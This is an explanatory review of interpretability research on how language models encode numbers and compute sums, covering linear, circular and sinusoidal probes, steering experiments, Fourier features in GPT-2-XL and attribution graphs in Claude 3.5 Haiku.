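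Zhu and colleagues tried to change a sum by pushing the hidden state along the number direction, and report in an appendix that this failed. The probe's prediction necessarily moved to the new value, but the model still wrote the original answer. They suspect that adding the vector moves the hidden state outside the region where the model normally operates, and that one would have to rotate the state instead. They leave open how to set a value precisely.

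Yao, Li and Liu argue that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, which would make the failure less surprising. The formula finds the smallest change to the hidden state that alters the probe's prediction. When a number is actually larger, the hidden state also changes in many other ways, and the later layers may depend on those changes.

Levy and Geva ran a stricter test on Llama 3 8B. They used prompts of the form "x + 0 =" with numbers from 0 to 999, changed the hidden state of x at layer 3, and adapted Zhu and colleagues' method to target a specific number. The model wrote exactly that number in less than 1 percent of cases. Picking a number at random would succeed 0.1 percent of the time. Levy and Geva's own method, which changes one digit at a time, succeeded in 10 to 15 percent of cases.

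This result doesn't contradict the 0.73. Levy and Geva changed the input in an early layer of a different model, while Zhu and colleagues changed the stored answer at six consecutive middle layers. An exact match is also a strict test for a direction that encodes only rough size. If the target is 700 and the model writes 680, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the direction has done about as well as a linear probe could. Levy and Geva don't report how close the misses were. Their result does show that, in this set-up, the linear direction alone doesn't determine which number the model writes.

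Other researchers have also had trouble using probes to steer models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, using probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. It tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, and none consistently improved the answers on new questions. One direction, trained by reinforcement learning, did better during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same length. These evaluations are small, but they show why steering experiments need a random-direction control and new test problems.

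*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a geometric reason why a number that a probe can read from a model's activations may not affect the output. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to count things mentioned in a passage. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99, but when the model had to choose among the nine digits, it was right only 13.7 percent of the time. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the output vectors of the digit tokens. Their cosine was at most 0.032 in absolute value, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel.

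Adding αd to the final hidden state changes the score of a token y by α · |u(y)| · cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and the token's output vector u(y). With a cosine of 0.032, the push has about 3 percent of the effect of an equal push along u(y). A push along such a direction can change the answer only if later layers convert it into a change that aligns better with the output vectors. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that steering works in the middle of the network but not near the end. But Garcia's probes read the tokens that mention the counted things, not the last token, so this explanation may not apply to the stored sum in Mistral.

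### What a convincing test would require

In a better steering experiment, researchers would predict the new answer before the push. Because the probes predict log-magnitude, a push that turns 95 into about 190 should turn 140 into about 280, and a push half as large should multiply each original answer by about 1.4. It would be fair to allow these predictions the same margin of error as the probe's. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the answer went from 6455 to 12515, a factor of 1.94, but they don't report whether other answers grew by a similar factor.

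Showing that the model adds using magnitudes would also require pushing one of the inputs. In 36 + 59, moving the state at 36 to where the probe reads 72 should change the answer from 95 to about 131. Levy and Geva did change an input, but their prompt was "x + 0 =", which a model can answer by copying x.

Yan's experiments on individual digits come much closer to this standard. To change the tens digit of 423 from 2 to 5, Yan used problems whose sums have a hundreds digit of 4. Among these, the direction for a tens digit of 5 is the average last-token state when the tens digit is 5, minus the average when it is not. Yan subtracted the direction for 2, added the direction for 5, and counted the edit as a success only if the model wrote 453. Yan chose the strength of the edits on a small set of problems and kept it fixed for the rest.

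Edits of this kind worked, but directions learned with one hundreds digit mostly failed with another. Yan found the same for units digits when the tens digit changed. For the sum of the units digits, matching directions from different contexts had an average cosine of 0.94 at layer 17 but 0.41 at layer 28. Rotating the directions to fit the new context largely restored the edits, while a random rotation or one fitted to the wrong context did not. Yan fitted each rotation using directions from the new context itself, so some of the recovery follows from the fitting.

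The failure without rotation is more relevant to the number direction, because it shows that no single vector changes a given digit in every sum in these layers of Llama 3. A fixed push along one line therefore could not set the answer exactly.

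## Recovering the exact number with circular and sinusoidal probes

Zhu and colleagues' linear probes recovered the rough size of a number but rarely its exact value. But the models' answers are often exact. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B got only 0.24 percent of sums of two numbers below 500 wrong, so it must hold exact values in some form. Levy and Geva recovered exact values by reading each digit separately, as an angle on a circle. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered whole numbers almost perfectly with a probe based on sine waves. Both probes assume that the encoding has a particular shape, which makes it harder to tell whether that shape is really in the model.

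### Errors that change one digit

Levy and Geva first asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000, and found that most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o, a more capable model, made too few mistakes on short sums to analyze, but on sums of 15 numbers most of its errors were also multiples of 10.

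Levy and Geva argue that a model that stored numbers as positions on a line would make different mistakes. Small inaccuracies would add up, and its answers would form a bell curve around the correct one, with errors of 1 or 2 the most common.

They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was wrong on 6 percent of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3 percent for the tens and 8 percent for the hundreds, so it did worst on the pairs that were furthest apart. If the model represented numbers on a line, 121 should be harder to tell from 122 than from 921.

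The addition errors have other possible explanations. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models estimate each carry from the next column alone. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the units. A model that misses this carry begins its answer with a 3 instead of a 4 and is wrong by exactly 100, even though it has read every digit correctly. A model that worked out the last digit exactly and the size of the answer only roughly would also make errors in multiples of 10. The errors are therefore good evidence against the model storing a number as a single position on a line, but weaker evidence that it stores each digit separately.

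### Reading each digit from a circle

Levy and Geva's circular probe assigns each digit t in base b a point on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, the digits are 36 degrees apart on a circle, so 9 is next to 0. The probe is a matrix P with two rows, each in effect a linear probe. Levy and Geva fit P so that Ph, its output for a hidden state h, is as close as possible to the correct digit's point on the circle. To decode a digit, they take the angle of Ph and multiply it by 10/360.

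For example, the tens digit of 36 belongs at 108 degrees, which is the point (−0.31, 0.95). If the probe gives (−0.25, 0.80), the angle is about 107 degrees and the decoded value is 2.98, which rounds to 3. The distance from the centre doesn't matter, and the angle can be off by up to 18 degrees without changing the decoded digit. A second probe on the same hidden state should give an angle near 216 degrees for the 6.

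The only nonlinear step is turning two weighted sums into an angle, so this is a small departure from a linear probe.

Levy and Geva ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the numbers up to 2,000, with each number alone as the prompt, and took the hidden state at its last token. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, so no test number occurred in training. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. These are some of the results, averaged over all layers from layer 3 onwards:

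| Base | Digits to get right | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the best layer, accuracy in base 10 was 0.96 for Llama and 1.00 for Mistral.

Bases 9 and 11 offer the fairest comparison with base 10, because they also require four correct digits. Base 2 is at a disadvantage because it requires 11. If errors are independent, getting all 11 right 16 percent of the time takes about 85 percent accuracy on each digit. Levy and Geva don't explain why base 5 does so well, but 5 divides 10, so a number's last base-5 digit depends only on its last decimal digit, and its last two base-5 digits depend only on its last two decimal digits.

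The probe fails in base 2000, where it has to read the whole number at once, but the hidden states could still contain the number's rough size. The numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe has to be 200 times as precise as for a decimal digit. It could place every number within one degree of its target and still get most of them wrong.

Mistral receives digits separately and, as expected, represents them. Llama 3 receives 36 as a single token, so it has to learn from the training text that the number contains a 3 and a 6. Levy and Geva fitted the Llama probes only on numerals, then also tested them on the words "zero" to "fifty". In the best layer, the probes recovered 68.6 percent of these numbers.

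### Flipping a digit

On the circle, each digit is opposite the one that is 5 higher or lower. Reversing a hidden state within the probe's plane should therefore add 5 to one digit, or subtract 5, and leave the others alone. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. If c is the part of the hidden state h that lies in this plane, the change is

h′ = h − c − a·c

The first subtraction removes the old digit, and the second inserts its opposite, scaled by a. Levy and Geva made this change at layer 3, using the same "x + 0 =" prompts as in their linear steering test.

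The model wrote exactly the intended number in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10 percent for the tens. About half of the answers were close, including cases where the digit changed but was off by one. Steering along a linear direction did far worse, with a success rate of less than 1 percent.

Levy and Geva's baseline, which picks a whole number at random, is easy to beat. A stricter baseline would replace only the chosen digit with a random one. That would give the intended number in 10 percent of cases and land within one step of it in about 28 percent. The rate of exact successes is barely above 10 percent. The results within one step are better evidence that opposite points on the circle stand for digits 5 apart.

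The experiment does not show why most of the flips fail. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold a second representation of the number, or that some of the information has already moved to later tokens by layer 3. They set a to 19, the largest value at which the model still answered with a number, so the reversed part was 19 times its normal length. That state is far from anything the model normally produces, which may also explain some of the failures.

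A flip also tests only one rotation. If the model uses the circle, turning the state by 36 degrees should raise the digit by one, but Levy and Geva didn't try this. Because the prompts only add 0, the experiment doesn't show that the model adds with these circles.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a test on real sums in which researchers identified neurons tied to one digit position and copied their activations from one problem into another. For example, copying the activations of the hundreds neurons from 123 + 562 = 685 into 123 + 456 = 579 should change the answer to 679. The swaps mainly raised the probability of answers in which only the targeted digit changes. This supports digit-by-digit processing but not circular encoding in particular, because the swap works the same way whatever shape the code has.

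### Why digits would resist noise

Levy and Geva suggest that a model splits a number into digits, even when it receives the number as one token, because digits protect the number from noise. If the model stores 120 as a single value and an operation introduces a 1 percent error, the result is 121.2 and the model writes 121. If it stores 1, 2 and 0 separately, a 1 percent error in each is too small to change any of them, and the model can correct the error afterwards.

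For a fair comparison, the noise should be the same share of the range in both codes. On a line from 0 to 999, an error of more than about 0.05 percent of the range gives the wrong number. On a digit circle, the digit can still be read correctly with an error of up to 18 degrees out of 360, or 5 percent, which is 100 times as much. Three circles use six dimensions and the line uses one, but the extra dimensions explain little of the advantage, because storing the value six times on a line and averaging the copies would reduce random noise only by a factor of about 2.4.

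So the argument holds, provided the model corrects the digits between steps. Levy and Geva didn't test whether it does. Without correction, noise would build up on the circles too when a model adds seven numbers.

The argument also gives no particular reason for base 10, since circles with 9 or 11 positions would tolerate nearly as much noise. Levy and Geva attribute the base to the training text, where models often need a number's decimal digits.

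A digit code produces rare large errors instead of frequent small ones. If noise pushes the hundreds digit just past the 18-degree limit, the number changes by 100. This fits the mistakes in the seven-number sums.

### Sine waves in number embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues studied embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. All of these models have one token for each number from 0 to 999.

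Each number has only one embedding, which is a problem for an ordinary classifier. It learns separate weights for every possible answer, so it could never identify a number that was missing from its training data. The sinusoidal probe avoids this by describing every number with the same formula. It gives each candidate number n a score,

score(n) = (Ax) · (Bs(n))

and picks the n with the highest score. Here x is the embedding and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies. The probe learns the matrices A and B, which reduce both to 100 entries so that it can compare them.

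For example, a wave that repeats every ten numbers is at 216 degrees for 36 and every other number ending in 6. A wave that repeats every hundred numbers is at 129.6 degrees for 36, which separates it from 46 and 56. This second wave moves a little with every number, whereas Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit stays at the same point from 30 to 39.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared this probe with three others: a linear probe for the value, a linear probe for its logarithm, and a version of the sinusoidal probe that used binary digits instead of waves. They held out a twentieth of the numbers at a time, and the two score-based probes selected from all 1,000 numbers.

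The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate throughout and was nearly perfect for almost every model. For Llama 3 1B, it was wrong only on 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6 percent. The numerical value is therefore already encoded precisely before the first layer.

OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong. A model can evidently add very well without regular waves in its embeddings, though they may form in later layers.

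Some evidence suggests that the other models use the pattern. In Llama 3 1B, 4.6 percent of the addition errors involved a number that the probe misread. The probe misread four numbers, but only one of them, the number 4, was in the range used for the addition problems (1 to 499). It would appear in about 0.4 percent of problems, so it appeared in errors roughly 11 times as often as expected by chance. Across other models and tasks, the share of errors involving misread numbers ranged from 0 to 41 percent.

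The researchers then adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe read them correctly. This lowered the error rate from 17.6 to 13.0 percent in additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent in multiplications. The experiment was small, but it changed the model's answers by changing only how well the embeddings fitted the waves.

### The same waves across models and layers

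If the waves were an accident of training, they should differ between models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured which numbers have similar embeddings within each model and compared the results across models. For every pair of models, agreement was higher for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens, though some Phi models matched the rest less well.

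They also ranked the wave frequencies by strength and found that all the models had the same top 63. However, they chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement. Beyond about 250 frequencies, the models agreed more on random tokens than on numbers. They left out models with over 30 billion parameters, which excludes OLMo 2 32B.

The evidence from hidden states is stronger. Štefánik and colleagues designed a stricter probe in which each feature must follow a single sine wave, whereas the original probe could mix waves freely. They tested it on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical texts, again holding out some numbers. Accuracy was above 90 percent in most layers of the six models, and the weak results were mostly in the first and last layers.

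A probe fitted on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most of the other layers. This makes it less likely that each probe relied on a quirk of its own layer. Some of this consistency is expected, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

Probes fitted on ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts, but those fitted on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. This is a reason to be cautious about most of the experiments on addition, which use a single fixed template.

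For numbers longer than three digits, the last token's hidden state also contains earlier parts of the number. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the preceding token's digits with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly once numbers were longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

To test whether models use the waves, Štefánik and colleagues built a vector for each number from 0 to 999, starting from random values and adjusting it until the probe read it as that number. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into its hidden state. In the best cases, this corrected 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. They had to know the correct answer in advance, and they chose the best mixing proportion for each layer. Even so, a vector built from the probe alone could lead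 the model to write a particular number, which Zhu and colleagues' number direction couldn't do.

### Does the probe find the pattern or supply it?

Like a linear probe, a circular probe can succeed even if the model represents the digits only as unrelated labels. A matrix with two rows can map ten label vectors to any ten points in the plane, including evenly spaced points in order around a circle. Testing on new numbers doesn't rule this out, because each digit has appeared in the same position in many training numbers.

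Levy and Geva have some evidence that doesn't depend on fitted probes. They averaged Llama's hidden states for each tens digit and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they vary most. The digits formed a rough circle in numerical order.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried several probes for reading the first digit of the answer to three-digit additions from Gemma 2 2B, just before the model wrote it. A circular probe, a small neural network and logistic regression, which scores the ten digits separately and assumes no order, all reached about 92 percent accuracy in the last layers. A linear probe did poorly at every layer.

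We would expect this result if the digits lie on a circle. A single weighted sum projects the circle onto a line, so digits on opposite sides can get similar values. If the digits had ten unrelated label vectors, a linear probe could have given each digit its own value. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the linear probe's failure, because the other probes had more weights to fit and the same 560 training examples.

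Sun and colleagues found that probes could recover the correct digit even when the model went on to write a wrong one. But a probe could also get the answer by adding the inputs itself, so they checked layer 5, where other probes could already read the input digits with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. The correct answer was readable only in much later layers, so the probes were probably relying on the model's own computation.

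Kadlčík and colleagues tested their sinusoidal probe against two controls, one that replaced the embeddings with random vectors and one that shuffled the real embeddings among the numbers. Accuracy was 0 in both cases, so the waves alone can't identify a number the probe hasn't seen. Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on a control, and by that standard this probe is about as selective as a probe can be.

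But shuffling destroys every kind of order, so it can't show whether the embeddings contain smooth waves or separate digit labels. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, plus a constant. Labels for the units digit form such a pattern, so a probe with enough waves could read them too. Scrambling the digits consistently would help distinguish the two cases, but this control is missing here, as it was for the linear probes. The probe should still do well if the embeddings contain only labels, and worse if they contain a few smooth waves.

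*Convergent Evolution* warns against relying on periodic patterns alone. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same text and found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of all of them. A simple count of how often each number occurs in the text, which involves no model, also had these components.

These components didn't guarantee that the last digit was readable. Logistic regression recovered it from a transformer's embeddings with about 87 percent accuracy, but did no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's period-10 component was stronger.

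Fu and colleagues prove that a periodic component is necessary but not sufficient for reading the last digit in this way. Their proof uses a toy code that stores a number as A times its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the code stores 36 as 30.09, near the other numbers ending in 6. With B = 31, it stores 36 as 123, and numbers with different last digits alternate along the line. The period-10 component is equally strong in both cases, but for numbers up to 999, a linear classifier identifies the last digit almost perfectly when B = 0.03 and with at most 10.9 percent accuracy when B = 31.

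This weakens the finding that all models share the same top frequencies, since the models could have learned those frequencies from how often numbers occur in text. It doesn't undermine the accuracy of probes on new numbers. Fu and colleagues also found that logistic regression could read the last digit almost perfectly in existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Logistic regression assumes neither a circle nor waves, so at least the last digit can be recovered without building either shape into the probe.

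Models may differ in how much they rely on waves. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) searched Gemma 4 12B for directions at the end of the prompt that determine its answer. Replacing a hidden state's values along 22 such directions with those from another problem usually made the model write the other problem's answer. The 11 most wave-like directions produced only 23 percent of this effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Tokenization may explain some of the difference, because Gemma writes its answer one digit at a time, while Llama writes up to three digits at once.

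## Rough size and last digit computed separately in GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku

A rough estimate of a sum is enough to find the exact answer if you also know the last digit. If 36 + 59 is about 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95, because 85 and 105 are further from 92. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that GPT-2-XL combines a rough size with a last digit in this way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

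Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so a rough estimate combined with the last digit identifies the sum only if the estimate is within 5 of it. That is an error of about 5 percent for a sum of 95, but less than 0.1 percent for 6,912. The rough sizes that Zhu and colleagues' linear probes recovered might therefore be accurate enough for two-digit sums. With longer numbers, a model would also need information about the middle digits.

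### Small sums in GPT-2-XL

GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. It has a single token for every number up to 520, so Zhou and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 260, whose sums stay within that range. They worded each problem in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93" or "What is the sum of 15 and 93?". They fine-tuned the model on 27,400 problems and kept 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing. The total is close to the number of possible pairs when order is ignored, so the test set probably contains few training problems with the two numbers reversed. The fine-tuned model got 99.74 percent of the test problems right, making about nine mistakes.

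Zhou and colleagues applied the model's output vectors to the hidden state after each layer, as if that layer were the last, to see how the answer develops. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest score was rarely the right one but often within 10 of it. The model seems to estimate the sum before it computes it exactly.

They then did the same with the output of each attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) module separately. This gives a score from each module for every possible answer from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raise the scores of numbers close to 108. The MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 raises the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

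### Splitting the scores into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Here the list consists of one module's scores for the numbers n = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 520:

score(n) = c + Σₖ [aₖ cos(2πkn/520) + bₖ sin(2πkn/520)]

The k-th wave completes k cycles over the range, so its period is 520/k. The wave with k = 1 rises and falls once, the one with k = 52 repeats every ten numbers, and the one with k = 260 alternates between even and odd numbers. The values of aₖ and bₖ determine each wave's height and the position of its peaks.

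Zhou and colleagues call waves with k below 50 low-frequency and the rest high-frequency. The cutoff is a period of 10.4, so a wave that repeats every ten numbers narrowly qualifies as high-frequency. In the last 15 layers, the strongest high-frequency waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also produce strong low-frequency waves, but the attention modules don't.

For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 can peak at 106, 108 and 110, one with period 5 at 103, 108 and 113, and one with period 10 at 98, 108 and 118. They all agree on 108. If the four fast waves were equally strong and all peaked there, their sum would be:

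| Possible answer | Sum of the fast waves |
|---|---|
| 108 | 4 |
| 107 or 109 | −0.69 |
| 106 or 110 | 0.81 |
| 103 or 113 | 0 |
| 98 or 118 | 4 |

The fast waves clearly separate 108 from its neighbours but not from 98 or 118. The slow waves make that distinction by giving higher scores to numbers in the right region. In the model's final scores for this problem, the five strongest waves together are enough to make 108 the top answer.

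A single slow wave does little to distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.7 percent lower at 98 and 118, whereas one with period 52 is about 65 percent lower. Zhou and colleagues tested individual waves by removing all the others from the output of every module. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly even or odd 99.59 percent of the time. With only the period-520 wave, it was exactly right about 3.5 percent of the time, and its errors formed a bell curve around the correct sum. A bell curve that peaks at 3.5 percent has a standard deviation of about 11, which is too wide to choose reliably between 98, 108 and 118. The model must therefore get much of its estimate from the other slow waves.

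Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference in precision to the number of possible peak positions, which is two for a period-2 wave and 520 for a period-520 wave. The model doesn't learn to place the slow wave's peak exactly, and exact placement isn't necessary as long as the fast waves determine the last digit.

### Removing the slow or the fast waves

The waves could be present in the scores without being necessary for the answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues replaced each module's output with the closest vector whose scores contained none of the unwanted waves. They removed either all the slow waves or all the fast ones, with these results:

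| Waves removed | From all modules | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9 percent correct | 99.1 percent | 35.9 percent |
| Fast | 27.1 percent correct | 78.4 percent | 98.1 percent |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but their last digit was still right. Without fast waves in the attention modules, the answers were off by less than 6, so their size was about right but their last digit was often wrong.

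These error patterns are stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy. Removing the slow waves deletes up to 98 of the 1,600 directions in each module's output, and removing the fast waves deletes up to 422. Deleting that many random directions might also lower accuracy, but it would be unlikely to make the size of the answer wrong while leaving the last digit correct.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the answer and the attention modules mainly determine its last digit. The results for the slow waves support this well, since removing them from attention hardly affects accuracy. The division is less clear for the fast waves. Removing them from the MLPs alone raises the error rate from 0.26 to 1.9 percent, and removing them from both the MLPs and attention raises it far more than removing them from attention alone. The MLPs evidently help determine the last digit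 too, and can partly compensate when the fast waves are removed from attention.

The filters also show only which modules add a signal to the residual stream, not where the model calculated it. Attention brings in information from other positions, so it could be passing on a remainder that an MLP had already calculated at the token 93.

The model in these experiments had been trained on thousands of such sums, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving each model four solved examples in the prompt. The modules' scores contained the same fast waves. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 percent of cases, and Phi-2's in 73 percent. All of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also off by a multiple of 10, as were 87 percent of those from Google's PaLM 2. Missed carries can produce such errors too, and the researchers couldn't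 look inside these last three models, so the errors don't show which method those models use.

### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs instead of looking for waves. The substitute is made up of 30 million "features", artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time. They hoped each feature would respond to something a person can recognise, which ordinary neurons often don't. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer, then group similar features by hand and draw the connections as an attribution graph.

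To check what each feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 shows up as regularly spaced dots.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes to the answer:

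- For the size, features for adding a number near 57 activate features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. These activate features for a sum near 92.
- For the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 activate features for adding 6 and 9 in the last place. These activate features for a sum ending in 5.

The two routes then combine to give 95. The graph contains no separate step for carrying a 1 into the tens. A rough size near 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the tens digit.

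Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each route a lookup table, because they link particular inputs to a property of the result, much as people memorise that 6 + 9 is 15. A step of this kind is necessary because of how the features work. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs is above zero. If it receives separate inputs p(a) and q(b) from the two numbers, then

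[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its totals for both pairs would be positive. Those two totals add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter must also be positive, and the feature would respond to that pair too. It therefore can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, but it can do so in two steps if other features first respond to narrower combinations.

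### Changing the features

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its predictions in Claude. They reversed one group of features at a time, setting its activity to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 weakened the whole last-digit route but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Reversing the features for the approximate size of the inputs weakened the size route but did not affect the last digit. Reversing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread Claude's probabilities over a range of about five numbers.

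These results support the separation into two routes, but they aren't enough to predict exactly which wrong answer Claude will give. Adding 9 to 9 in the last place would explain the answer 98. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should make Claude add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific test on academic citations, where the lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active. One example is the end of a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit was the one they intended, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and the rest of the year stayed the same.

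The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was active again in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount. Claude therefore uses this part of its addition method well beyond prompts of the form "36+59=".

Claude's description of how it adds is not evidence of how it calculates. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had arrived at 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

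### How far to trust the tracing

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Some mechanisms could also be artefacts of the tools. The substitute reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, and a feature labelled "sum near 92" may split the computation in a way the model doesn't.

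Work on another model makes it less likely that the addition features are an artefact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly, without training a substitute. On the same set of 10,000 sums, they found individual neurons that respond to the last digit of the sum and others that respond to its tens digit. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also automated the grouping of neurons, which Lindsey and colleagues had done by hand. For 18 + 24, the program produced one group for sums near 42 and another for even sums. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found both an estimate of size and a signal for even numbers in GPT-2-XL.

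### What the two models have in common

The evidence from GPT-2-XL is broader, because Zhou and colleagues applied their filters to the whole test set and measured the model's accuracy. The evidence from Claude is more detailed, but the interventions cover only a few prompts. In both models, damaging the signal for either rough size or last digit leaves the other largely working, which is the best reason to think that the models compute them separately. They share this pattern even though GPT-2-XL was trained heavily on small sums and Claude is a general-purpose commercial model.

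The studies can't be compared on the roles of attention and MLPs, because Lindsey and colleagues replaced only the MLPs and took Claude's attention patterns as given. If attention played the same role in finding the last digit in Claude as in GPT-2-XL, their graphs wouldn't fully explain that role.

The results from Claude also don't show that it uses waves. A Fourier transform would find waves in the activity of a feature for sums ending in 5, but the feature could equally be a plain label for the digit 5. Some of Claude's other number features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a simple periodic pattern. Štefánik and colleagues found waves in the hidden states of six models, but they studied models storing numbers rather than adding them.

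Neither model's size signal has to lie along a line. Claude's signal consists of features that each cover a limited range, such as sums near 92. A linear probe could still read the size from them by giving each feature a weight equal to the middle of its range. But when the sum increases from 92 to 102, some features become less active and others more active, while those for much larger sums stay inactive. A push along the probe's direction would strengthen the features for all large sums at once. If Mistral 7B stores sums in a similar way, this would help explain why Zhu and colleagues could make its answers larger but couldn't set them to a chosen value.

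In GPT-2-XL, a wave with period 520 gives 0 and 520 the same score, so on its own it represents a circle as much as a line. Several slow waves together can distinguish small numbers from large ones, and a linear probe might recover a number's size from them fairly well.

### Where the fast waves come from

Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-XL network from random weights on only the addition problems. It reached 94.44 percent accuracy on the test problems. Most of its mistakes were off by one, and none were off by more than 2. Neither its embeddings nor its modules' scores contained the fast waves.

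A network that has to rely on size alone can therefore learn to estimate small sums almost exactly, far more precisely than the fine-tuned model, which got only 27.1 percent right without fast waves. The fast waves make this precision unnecessary, and the model that had them made far fewer mistakes.

The pre-trained model's embeddings already contain the waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues tested whether these embeddings make addition easier to learn, using GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Trained from random weights, the model got 53.95 percent of the test problems right. With the pre-trained embeddings held fixed and all other weights starting at random, it learned much faster and reached 100 percent in each of five runs.

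This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the embeddings rather than the rest of the pre-trained network. It doesn't show that the waves are responsible, because pre-trained embeddings also contain information about size. Zhou and colleagues' plots show numbers grouped by size as well as by whether they are multiples of 10. Isolating the waves' contribution would require removing only the waves from the embeddings before training.

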